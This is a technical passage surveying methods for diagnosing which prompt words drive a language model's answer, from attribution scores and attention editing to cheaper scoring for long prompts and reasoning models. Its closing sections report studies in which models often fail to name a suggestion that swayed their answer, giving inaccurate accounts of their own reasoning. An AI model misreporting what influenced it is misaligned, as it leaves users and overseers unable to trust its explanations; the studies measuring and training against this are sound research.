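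*Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial on the same cases, shows a heatmap that looks largely the same after this successful correction. In a mathematics problem from the tutorial, Gemma had to subtract $105 from $1,000 and answered $995 instead of $895, with the scores spread over many earlier numbers. The developer removed some calculation marks from the prompt in case they were interfering. The scores were then concentrated on the right numbers, but the answer was still wrong. The answer therefore still needs checking when an edit makes the heatmap look more sensible.

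### Comparing guided edits with random ones

Token Distribution Dynamics, or TDD, has a more informative test because it covers thousands of prompts and includes random edits. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, designed it to explain why a model prefers a target token to an alternative. In its simplest version, the model reads the prompt once, and after each token i one records the difference between their probabilities:

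rᵢ = P(target) − P(alternative)

The score of token i is rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁, the change in the difference when the model read that token. For example, the prompt could be "Tracy praises those lucky", with "guys" as the target and "guy" as the alternative. If the difference rose from 0.02 to 0.30 at "those", that word would score 0.28 (these figures are invented). Another version starts from the end of the prompt and adds earlier tokens one at a time. Feng and colleagues chose their edits using the sum of both scores.

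To reduce toxic language, the researchers took 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke it and replaced the highest-scoring 15% of tokens with spaces. To change the sentiment of GPT-2's continuations, they replaced one token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative" or "positive". They then repeated the experiments with random scores, keeping the number and type of edits the same.

| How they chose the tokens | Average toxicity | Negative continuations | Positive continuations |
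|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.49 | 48% | 52% |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 81% | 72% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 0.26 | 85% | 75% |
| TDD | 0.20 | 87% | 78% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that TDD succeeds mainly because it finds the right tokens, but most of its effect came from editing the prompt at all. Random edits achieved about 62% of TDD's reduction in toxicity, 85% of its increase in negative continuations and 77% of its increase in positive ones. Using TDD's scores to choose the tokens did increase the effect, and with so many prompts, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

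That makes sense for sentiment, since putting the word "positive" almost anywhere in a short prompt is likely to affect what follows. The word's position could also account for part of TDD's advantage. In one example, TDD chose the last word of "In the end, that probably means simply". After that word was replaced with "positive", GPT-2 continued directly from it with "things will happen". If TDD often chose the last word, always replacing that word might work just as well without computing any scores.

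The study compares guided and unguided edits at an equal number of edits, but the guided edits take more computation because TDD has to score the tokens. One could instead use that extra computation to try several random edits and keep the best. Goethals and colleagues, who used paraphrases of random sentences as a control, also didn't count the computation needed to find their explanations.

Removing each token of a 100-token prompt in turn takes 100 runs, as many as sampling 20 answers to each of five rewordings. A fair comparison would give each approach 100 runs and then test its best prompt on newly sampled answers.

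### Directing attention to a neglected word

Attention Bias Optimization, or ABO, changes how strongly the model attends to a token, which makes it possible to test a neglected instruction without rewording it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, assign each prompt token i a number αᵢ and add it to that token's attention logits, the raw values that become attention weights, throughout the network. They then search for the numbers that minimise:

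−ln P(target) + λ × (sum over all i of σ(αᵢ))

The first term is small when the target token is probable. The second penalises large values of α, because the sigmoid function σ converts each α to a number between 0 and 1 that grows with α. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token ends up with a high α only if attending to it makes the target more probable, so α serves as the token's importance score.

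Zhang and colleagues repeated the toxicity and sentiment experiments on Mistral-7B. When they used ABO to guide the replacement of one token, the share of negative continuations rose from 53.6% to 89.7%, or the share of positive ones from 46.4% to 81.5%, depending on the target sentiment. With TDD, the shares reached only 75.4% and 59.9%. ABO also lowered average toxicity from 0.53 to 0.24. These results compare ABO with other scoring methods but not with random edits, so it's unclear how much of the change came from choosing the right tokens.

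They also used attention to correct mistakes in mathematics. In one problem, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A small reasoning model took 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. When the researchers increased its attention to "remaining", it took 25% of the 16 students left and correctly answered 60%. They did the same with 50 problems that the model had misread, and it then solved 45 of them.

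This suggests that the models can solve such problems when they take the neglected word into account. It isn't evidence that ABO's scores find those words, because the researchers chose them by hand. They also don't describe a control that increased attention to other words, and testing only failed problems can make any change look effective. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 70% of the time. On average, it will fail 30 at the first attempt, and rerunning those 30 will "correct" 21. To rule this out, the researchers could rerun the failed problems unchanged, then again with extra attention on a word that shouldn't matter.

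### Keeping only the text that the answer used

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues) uses scores to shorten a prompt instead of rewording it. To find which sentences of a supplied text led to an answer, the method removes random sets of sentences, measures the probability of that same answer each time, and fits a model that gives each sentence one weight as its score. The fitting procedure favours solutions where most weights are zero, and as few as 32 runs can be enough for a text of about 100 sentences.

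Llama-3-8B first answered each question from the full text, then again from only the k highest-scoring sentences, to see whether the shorter text improved the answer. Answers to 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks were scored by their word overlap with the correct answer. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, the score rose by 3.1% with four sentences but fell by 1.3% with only one. On Natural Questions, which uses whole Wikipedia articles, the largest gain was 1.3%, with 32 sentences.

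These gains are small, and they may slightly overstate what a user would get by fixing k beforehand, because they are the best results from several values of k on the same questions. The main results compare the shortened text only with the full text. A control would keep the same number of sentences but choose them by a method that needs less computation, such as similarity to the question. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from removing irrelevant text, and the scores would be unnecessary.

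Keeping only the highest-scoring sentences may also fail to correct a wrong answer, because those are the sentences that made it probable. If the model was wrong because it misread one of them, that sentence stays in the prompt, while a sentence that contains the right answer but had little effect on the first answer may be removed. Pruning is more likely to help when the model found the relevant passage but irrelevant text interfered with its use.

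### Improving a prompt without finding the cause

A user who only wants a better answer may not need a diagnosis. They can instead write several versions of the prompt and choose the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed this method after finding that prompts with lower perplexity tended to work better across a wide range of tasks. They generated paraphrases automatically and kept those with the lowest perplexity.

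Like the Argonne approach, this method favors words to which the model assigns high probability, but it scores the whole prompt and doesn't use the answer. It can therefore help choose between prompts before the model has given a poor answer, but it doesn't identify which unfamiliar word matters. The success of "Passentence" also suggests that familiar wording isn't always better. The evidence comes from older models, and for the reasons given earlier, a chat model's perplexity on user text may be a poor guide.

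Automatic prompt search selects prompts by their results instead. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues have a language model read records of an AI system's attempts at a task, describe what went wrong and propose a new prompt. The method keeps the prompts that do best on different examples and builds further changes on them. On the tasks they tested, it did better than a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and it used far fewer attempts.

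GEPA generates hypotheses about causes, but it selects prompts by whether the results improve, and a wrong explanation can still lead to a useful edit. It needs a set of examples and a way to score the answers, so it is better suited to improving a prompt that a company uses thousands of times than to fixing a single disappointing reply. The more prompts a search tries, the more likely the best-scoring one did well by chance, so that prompt's final score should come from examples not used in the search.

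Jain and colleagues keep the wording fixed and change only how the prompt is split into tokens. They take one greedy answer from each split and count a problem as solved if any answer is correct. This recovered some solutions that ordinary sampling missed, though it could hurt performance on easy problems. The method is useful where a program can check the answers, such as by running tests on generated code, because otherwise the user can't tell which answer is right.

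If a search finds that a longer prompt with six changes works better, the user can adopt it without knowing which changes helped. But if a confirmed diagnosis is that an old figure in the prompt shifts answers towards that figure, the user can also remove such figures from other prompts. Whether this saves enough work to justify the scoring depends on how often the fault recurs, which users can find out by trying the edit on fresh prompts.

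## Long prompts, closed models and models that reason before answering

Most of the evidence comes from prompts of a few dozen words and from models small enough to run on one machine. In 2026, people often send thousands of tokens to a much larger model on a company's servers, and the model may write pages of reasoning before it answers. Long prompts make the scores slow to compute, and a closed model may not provide the probabilities needed to compute them. When a model reasons first, a prompt word can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning, and some of the methods miss this effect.

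### What the full calculation costs

Computing the attribution score requires trying every vocabulary token in every prompt position. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, like that of Llama 3.2, a 30-token prompt requires about 3.85 million runs of the model, each on a changed prompt and the fixed response. Shilpika and colleagues measured the total time in GPU hours on an A100 data-centre GPU, even though their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The time rose with vocabulary size.

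If a processor ran 100 evaluations per second, the 30-token prompt would take 10.7 hours. A prompt of 3,000 tokens would need 100 times as many evaluations, and each would take longer because the model has more text to process.

Trying only the 100 most probable candidates in each position reduces the 3.85 million evaluations to 3,000, which take 30 seconds at the same speed. Choosing the candidates takes almost no compute, because one run on the original prompt gives the prior probability of every token in every position.

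However, the prior depends only on the text before the open position. In the story about the police officer, thousands of words can follow the opening "The", and the 100 most probable might not include "customs" or "security". One can always add the word the user wrote, but not alternatives one doesn't know about.

A token with a tiny weight can also determine the score. Suppose the response is a paragraph with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ after the user's word and after each of the other 99 candidates. The truncated score is zero. If an excluded token has a weight of 0.0001 but raises the paragraph's probability to 10⁻¹⁵, it adds 10⁻¹⁹ to the average. The full average is then 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the full score is −2.40. A 10% increase in the probability of each of about 120 tokens is enough to raise the paragraph's probability by this factor of 100,000.

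Shilpika and colleagues leave truncation to future work, so it's unclear how often such errors occur. Doubling the number of candidates and checking whether the score changes would catch some of them. For one or two suspicious words, computing the full sum may still be feasible, at 128,256 evaluations per word.

### Cheaper scores for long prompts

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation needed for a simpler score. This score measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response falls when one sentence or paragraph is deleted. Scoring every sentence in a 100-sentence text directly takes 100 runs on nearly the whole text, plus one on the original.

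One way to reduce the computation is to cache intermediate results. A model's internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting the 60th sentence leaves the values for the first 59 unchanged. Reusing them saves about half of the computation on average, and the scores stay the same apart from rounding. The saving is much smaller when the response is long, because the response comes after the prompt and the model has to process it again each time. With a 30-token prompt and a 500-token response, caching would save only about 3% when replacing one token at a time.

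AttriBoT can also test paragraphs before sentences. If the 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs, it deletes each paragraph in turn and keeps only the two whose deletion has the largest effect. It then deletes each of the 20 sentences in those two paragraphs in turn. This takes 30 runs instead of 100, and the last 20 process only a fifth of the text, so the total computation falls by a factor of 7.7.

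This search assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on questions from HotpotQA, but the assumption can fail when information is repeated. If one paragraph states a misleading figure twice, the search may find the paragraph but neither of the sentences responsible. If two paragraphs each state the figure once, the search may discard both at the start.

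The third way to reduce computation is to use a smaller model of the same family for scoring. For example, if Llama 3.1 70B writes the response, the 8B version can measure how the deletions affect that response's probability, with about a ninth of the computation. The small model can also make a first selection of passages for the large model to score again. When the small model kept half of the passages, that half included 90% of the relevant ones.

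Together, these savings can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response takes a thirtieth of the time it takes to generate it. The tests used questions with supporting documents, where a few passages usually contain the answer. A small model may agree with a large one about which passages those are but not make the same mistakes. The two Qwen3 models, for example, did not make the same mistakes with the comma-free itinerary. A diagnosis from a stand-in therefore needs testing on the model that gave the bad answer.

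AttriBoT can narrow the search for single tokens, although it doesn't score them itself. If it finds three relevant sentences of 20 tokens each in a 3,000-token prompt, trying 100 candidates at each of those 60 token positions takes 6,000 evaluations, compared with 300,000 for the whole prompt.

### What a closed model has to return

The methods differ in how much information they need from a model:

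| What the user can get | What the user can measure |
|---|---|
| Only the text of answers | How often a fault occurs before and after an edit |
| Log-probabilities of the tokens the model writes, with the leading alternatives | How an edit shifts the choice between a wrong token and a contrast token, if the text before them is the same |
| Log-probabilities of any text the user supplies | How deleting or replacing prompt tokens affects a fixed response |
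| The full next-token distribution at every prompt position as well | The attribution score and contextual entropy |
| The model's weights and internal values | Relevance propagation, DeltaTrace and experiments that edit internal values |

The OpenAI setting described earlier doesn't provide enough information to compute the attribution score. Providers can add or remove such settings from one model to the next, so users need to check the documentation for the exact model they are diagnosing.

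With a service that continues a text, one can cut the prompt off just before a word and read the probabilities for the next word. These give the prior, or at least its leading candidates. A chat service starts a reply at that point, so its probabilities are for the opening of an answer and don't show what the model expected the user to write.

One workaround is to copy the closed model's answer into an open model and compute the scores there. AttriBoT's results support this only for models of the same family. An open model from another developer may assign the answer a low probability because of its style, and may react to the prompt differently.

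Sampling needs only the text of a model's answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Did the Model Use That?* to test whether a suggested answer had influenced a model. They asked a question once with the suggestion in the prompt, then four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the first answer matched it and at most one of the other four did. They counted it as non-influential if the first answer didn't match it or if at least three of the other four matched it. They left out cases where the first answer and exactly two of the other four matched it.

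Four samples can distinguish a strong influence from no influence, but they can't identify an intermediate one. Suppose a model gives a suggested answer that it would have given 40% of the time without the suggestion. This rule would classify the suggestion as influential in 48% of such cases and non-influential in 18%, and exclude the other 35%.

Sampling is also poor at detecting changes in rare errors. If an edit doubles the probability of a wrong token from 0.7% to 1.4%, its log-probability rises by 0.69, which one can read directly. Sampling alone would take about 3,300 answers to each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a whole paragraph, one has to count the answers that contain the fault, because the exact paragraph will hardly ever recur.

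### Holding the reasoning fixed or generating it again

A model that reasons before answering may use a prompt word early in its reasoning and then rely mostly on what it has already written. Suppose such a model gets the question about the height of Mount Bartle Frere, with and without the bank balance of $1,622. While reasoning, it recalls either the old height or the 2016 survey. The probabilities below are invented.

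| | With the bank balance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recalls the old height | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The reasoning recalls the survey | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer after recalling the old height | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer after recalling the survey | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the bank balance, the probability of a wrong answer is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. Without it, the probability is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23. The balance therefore raises the chance of a wrong answer by 54 percentage points.

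If we remove the bank balance but keep the reasoning that recalled the old height, the probability of the final answer stays at 0.95. The balance appears to have had no effect, but only because it influenced the answer entirely through the reasoning, which we held fixed. Tan and colleagues' small check with thinking mode has the same limitation, since they explained a choice between two tokens given the reasoning already written.

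Scoring the reasoning together with the answer makes the effect measurable again. The combined text is four times as probable with the bank balance, so its log-probability is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. But this score also counts changes in the reasoning's wording that don't affect the answer. If the word "please" made each of 1,000 reasoning tokens 0.5% more probable, it would score 5.0, more than three times as much as the bank balance, without affecting the height.

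Generating new reasoning for each prompt measures the effect the user cares about, including any changes in the reasoning. It also adds noise, and it is slow because the model has to write tokens one at a time, whereas it can score a fixed text in a single pass. In 20 answers to each prompt, we would expect about 15 errors with the bank balance and 5 without it, a clear difference. If an edit reduced the error rate only from 77% to 67%, we would need about 310 answers to each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, testing that edit would take 3.1 million tokens across the two prompts.

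Someone with access to the probabilities can sometimes reuse the reasoning already sampled. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the edited prompt divided by its probability under the original one. Here the reasoning that recalls the old height gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the reasoning that recalls the survey gets 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The weighted error rate is:

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.23

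This is the correct rate for the prompt without the bank balance, even though the model generated no new text. However, a small edit can change the probability of a long piece of reasoning by a factor of thousands. One or two samples may then receive nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable. If a service hides the reasoning, the user can't hold it fixed or reweight it and has to compare newly generated answers.

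### DeltaTrace on long responses

DeltaTrace divides the change in a fixed response's log-probability among the prompt tokens. It can cover the reasoning and the answer together, and Liang and colleagues also used it on the answer alone for some tasks. Scoring only the answer leaves out effects that pass through the reasoning, while scoring both includes changes in the reasoning's wording.

The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens it scores. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds in total to process 16 examples and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory. Excluding the model itself, memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. It would grow with the square of the length if the method stored a value for every pair of tokens.

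Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace mainly with FlashTrace, which finds the earlier tokens that supported a part of the response, then the tokens that supported those, so it can trace an answer through the reasoning to the prompt. On 48 HotpotQA questions, they checked whether the highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every fact needed for the answer. With Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP succeeded on 42 questions, DeltaTrace on 41 and FlashTrace on 36. With Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some of the usual attention with a running memory, DeltaTrace succeeded on 46 and FlashTrace on 28.

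DeltaTrace did much worse when a response depended on many passages. In one set of tests, the researchers hid numbers in a long text and asked the model for several of them. When the model had to retrieve two numbers, the 10% of tokens that DeltaTrace scored highest contained 67% of the relevant text. When it had to retrieve eight, they contained only 14%, compared with about 10% for tokens chosen at random. The 10% limit may be part of the problem, since it may not leave room for all eight passages.

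These tests show whether a method finds the text that a response needed, but not whether it finds the word that made the reasoning go wrong. They cover only models with about eight or nine billion parameters.

### Tracing an unacknowledged suggestion

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied a case where they already knew which words were the cause. They gave two models accounts of ethical conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. They added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" to half of the prompts.

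This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 E4B, and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found mentions of the suggestion in four of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's. The search may have missed some mentions, but reading the reasoning would often not have revealed the suggestion's influence.

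To find the influence, the researchers fed the model the same response with and without the suggestion and compared the probabilities of the most likely next tokens at every position. This can reveal changes that don't appear in the text. For example, the suggestion might make "guilty" much more probable where the response says "upset". They used some responses written with the suggestion and others written without it, so the comparison wasn't limited to one kind of reasoning.

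They then trained a small network to edit the model's internal values at each position, so that the model would read one version of the prompt but make the predictions it would have made for the other. For DeepSeek, the edits removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of predictions. Finally, they scored each position by how much its edit contributed.

In Gemma, many of the highest scores fell on whitespace and delimiters. If scores were unrelated to token type, about 5% of each token's occurrences would be among the top 5% of scores. The share was 29.5% for both a four-space indent and the word "wrong", which appears in the question, and 23.1% for a blank line.

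The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. Full stops and commas are among the most frequent high-scoring tokens, but only because they are so common. Just 5.3% of full stops and 4.3% of commas made the top 5%, about what chance would produce. The rates were much higher for the words "wrong" (34.1%) and "user" (28.0%).

Im and colleagues checked these results without the trained network. They copied internal values from the run with one prompt into the run with the other, at the positions of the question and the filler tokens (whitespace for Gemma, line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek). This removed 16.2% of the difference in predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. In all their tests, copying at the chosen positions had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of copying at the same number of random positions. The chosen positions therefore carry part of the suggestion's influence, but most of the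 difference remained.

The added sentence caused the verdict, not the spaces. The model seems to have carried information about that sentence forward in the internal values at later positions, including spaces in its own response, so deleting spaces from the prompt wouldn't be a sensible repair. The scores show where editing the internal values changes the predictions, which isn't what scores for prompt words measure. A high score on an indent gives little indication of what to reword to someone who doesn't already suspect the added sentence.

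### Asking the model what it used

The easiest approach is to ask the model which information its answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues tested this on eleven frontier models, using 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The models had to end each answer with a line naming any information they had relied on, or "none". The researchers compared this line with the results of the sampling test described above.

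| Model | Named an influential suggestion | Named a non-influential suggestion | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy averages how often the model named suggestions that mattered and how often it left out those that didn't. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53. Random guessing would score 0.50, as would always writing "none". The best of the eleven models scored 0.66.

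Reliability also depended on where the information appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, but 92% of the influential answer keys that the researchers placed in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. GPT-5 never named an influential answer key, although there were only eight such cases. A model that reliably reports one source may therefore not report others.

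This is difficult partly because an answer can agree with a suggestion without depending on it. If a user suggests Paris and the model would have answered Paris anyway, the suggestion counts as non-influential under the sampling test. To judge influence correctly, a model has to predict how it would have answered a different prompt, and seeing the suggestion may not help it do that.

Zhou and colleagues used a method called CREDIT to train models to do better. It has a model answer questions with and without a piece of information, rewrites the final line to match the result, and trains the model on the corrected answers. On a test set of 105 questions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It rose from 0.49 to 0.77 among answers that agreed with the suggestion, where a model can't succeed just by comparing its answer with the suggestion.

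Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't have the same effect. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, so the training wouldn't have helped a user who sees only the answer.

CREDIT also didn't carry over to every kind of information. For notes in the system prompt, which the training didn't include, balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and another AI's answer was the influential one, the trained Qwen models named it in only 8–9% of cases. Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning the model without each piece of information as the reference standard.

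They tested whole suggestions, but a diagnosis may need to identify a single word. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked models for that level of detail. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B made these decisions on ten datasets. To explain them, the models scored the importance of each field or word and proposed a change to the records that would reverse the decision.

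The scores depended on how the researchers asked for them. They tried three prompting styles and compared the resulting rankings of the fields using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the rankings "model, sensor, price" and "model, price, sensor" agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5.

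The two kinds of explanation rarely picked out the same words. On average, at most 5% of the words that a model proposed to change were among those it had scored as most important. If the word "D850" was really the reason a model judged two cameras to be different, one would expect it to appear in many of the proposed changes, though not necessarily all, because several different edits may reverse a decision.

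Teofili and colleagues found that methods which change the records and observe the model's decisions gave more trustworthy explanations but required far more runs. Their own method, ELLMER, narrows the search by asking the model for importance scores with all three prompting styles. It keeps the words the model most often ranks highly, starting with five, and tests changes only to those. They report quality comparable to the full search and, in the best case, about a tenth of the cost.

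The same procedure could work with a closed chat model, since it needs only the text of answers. The user asks in several ways which parts of the prompt mattered, then removes or rewords each part the model names and samples new answers. This will miss any cause that the model never names. Nine of the eleven frontier models named influential suggestions in less than a third of cases, so the user should also test a few words or sentences that the model didn't mention.
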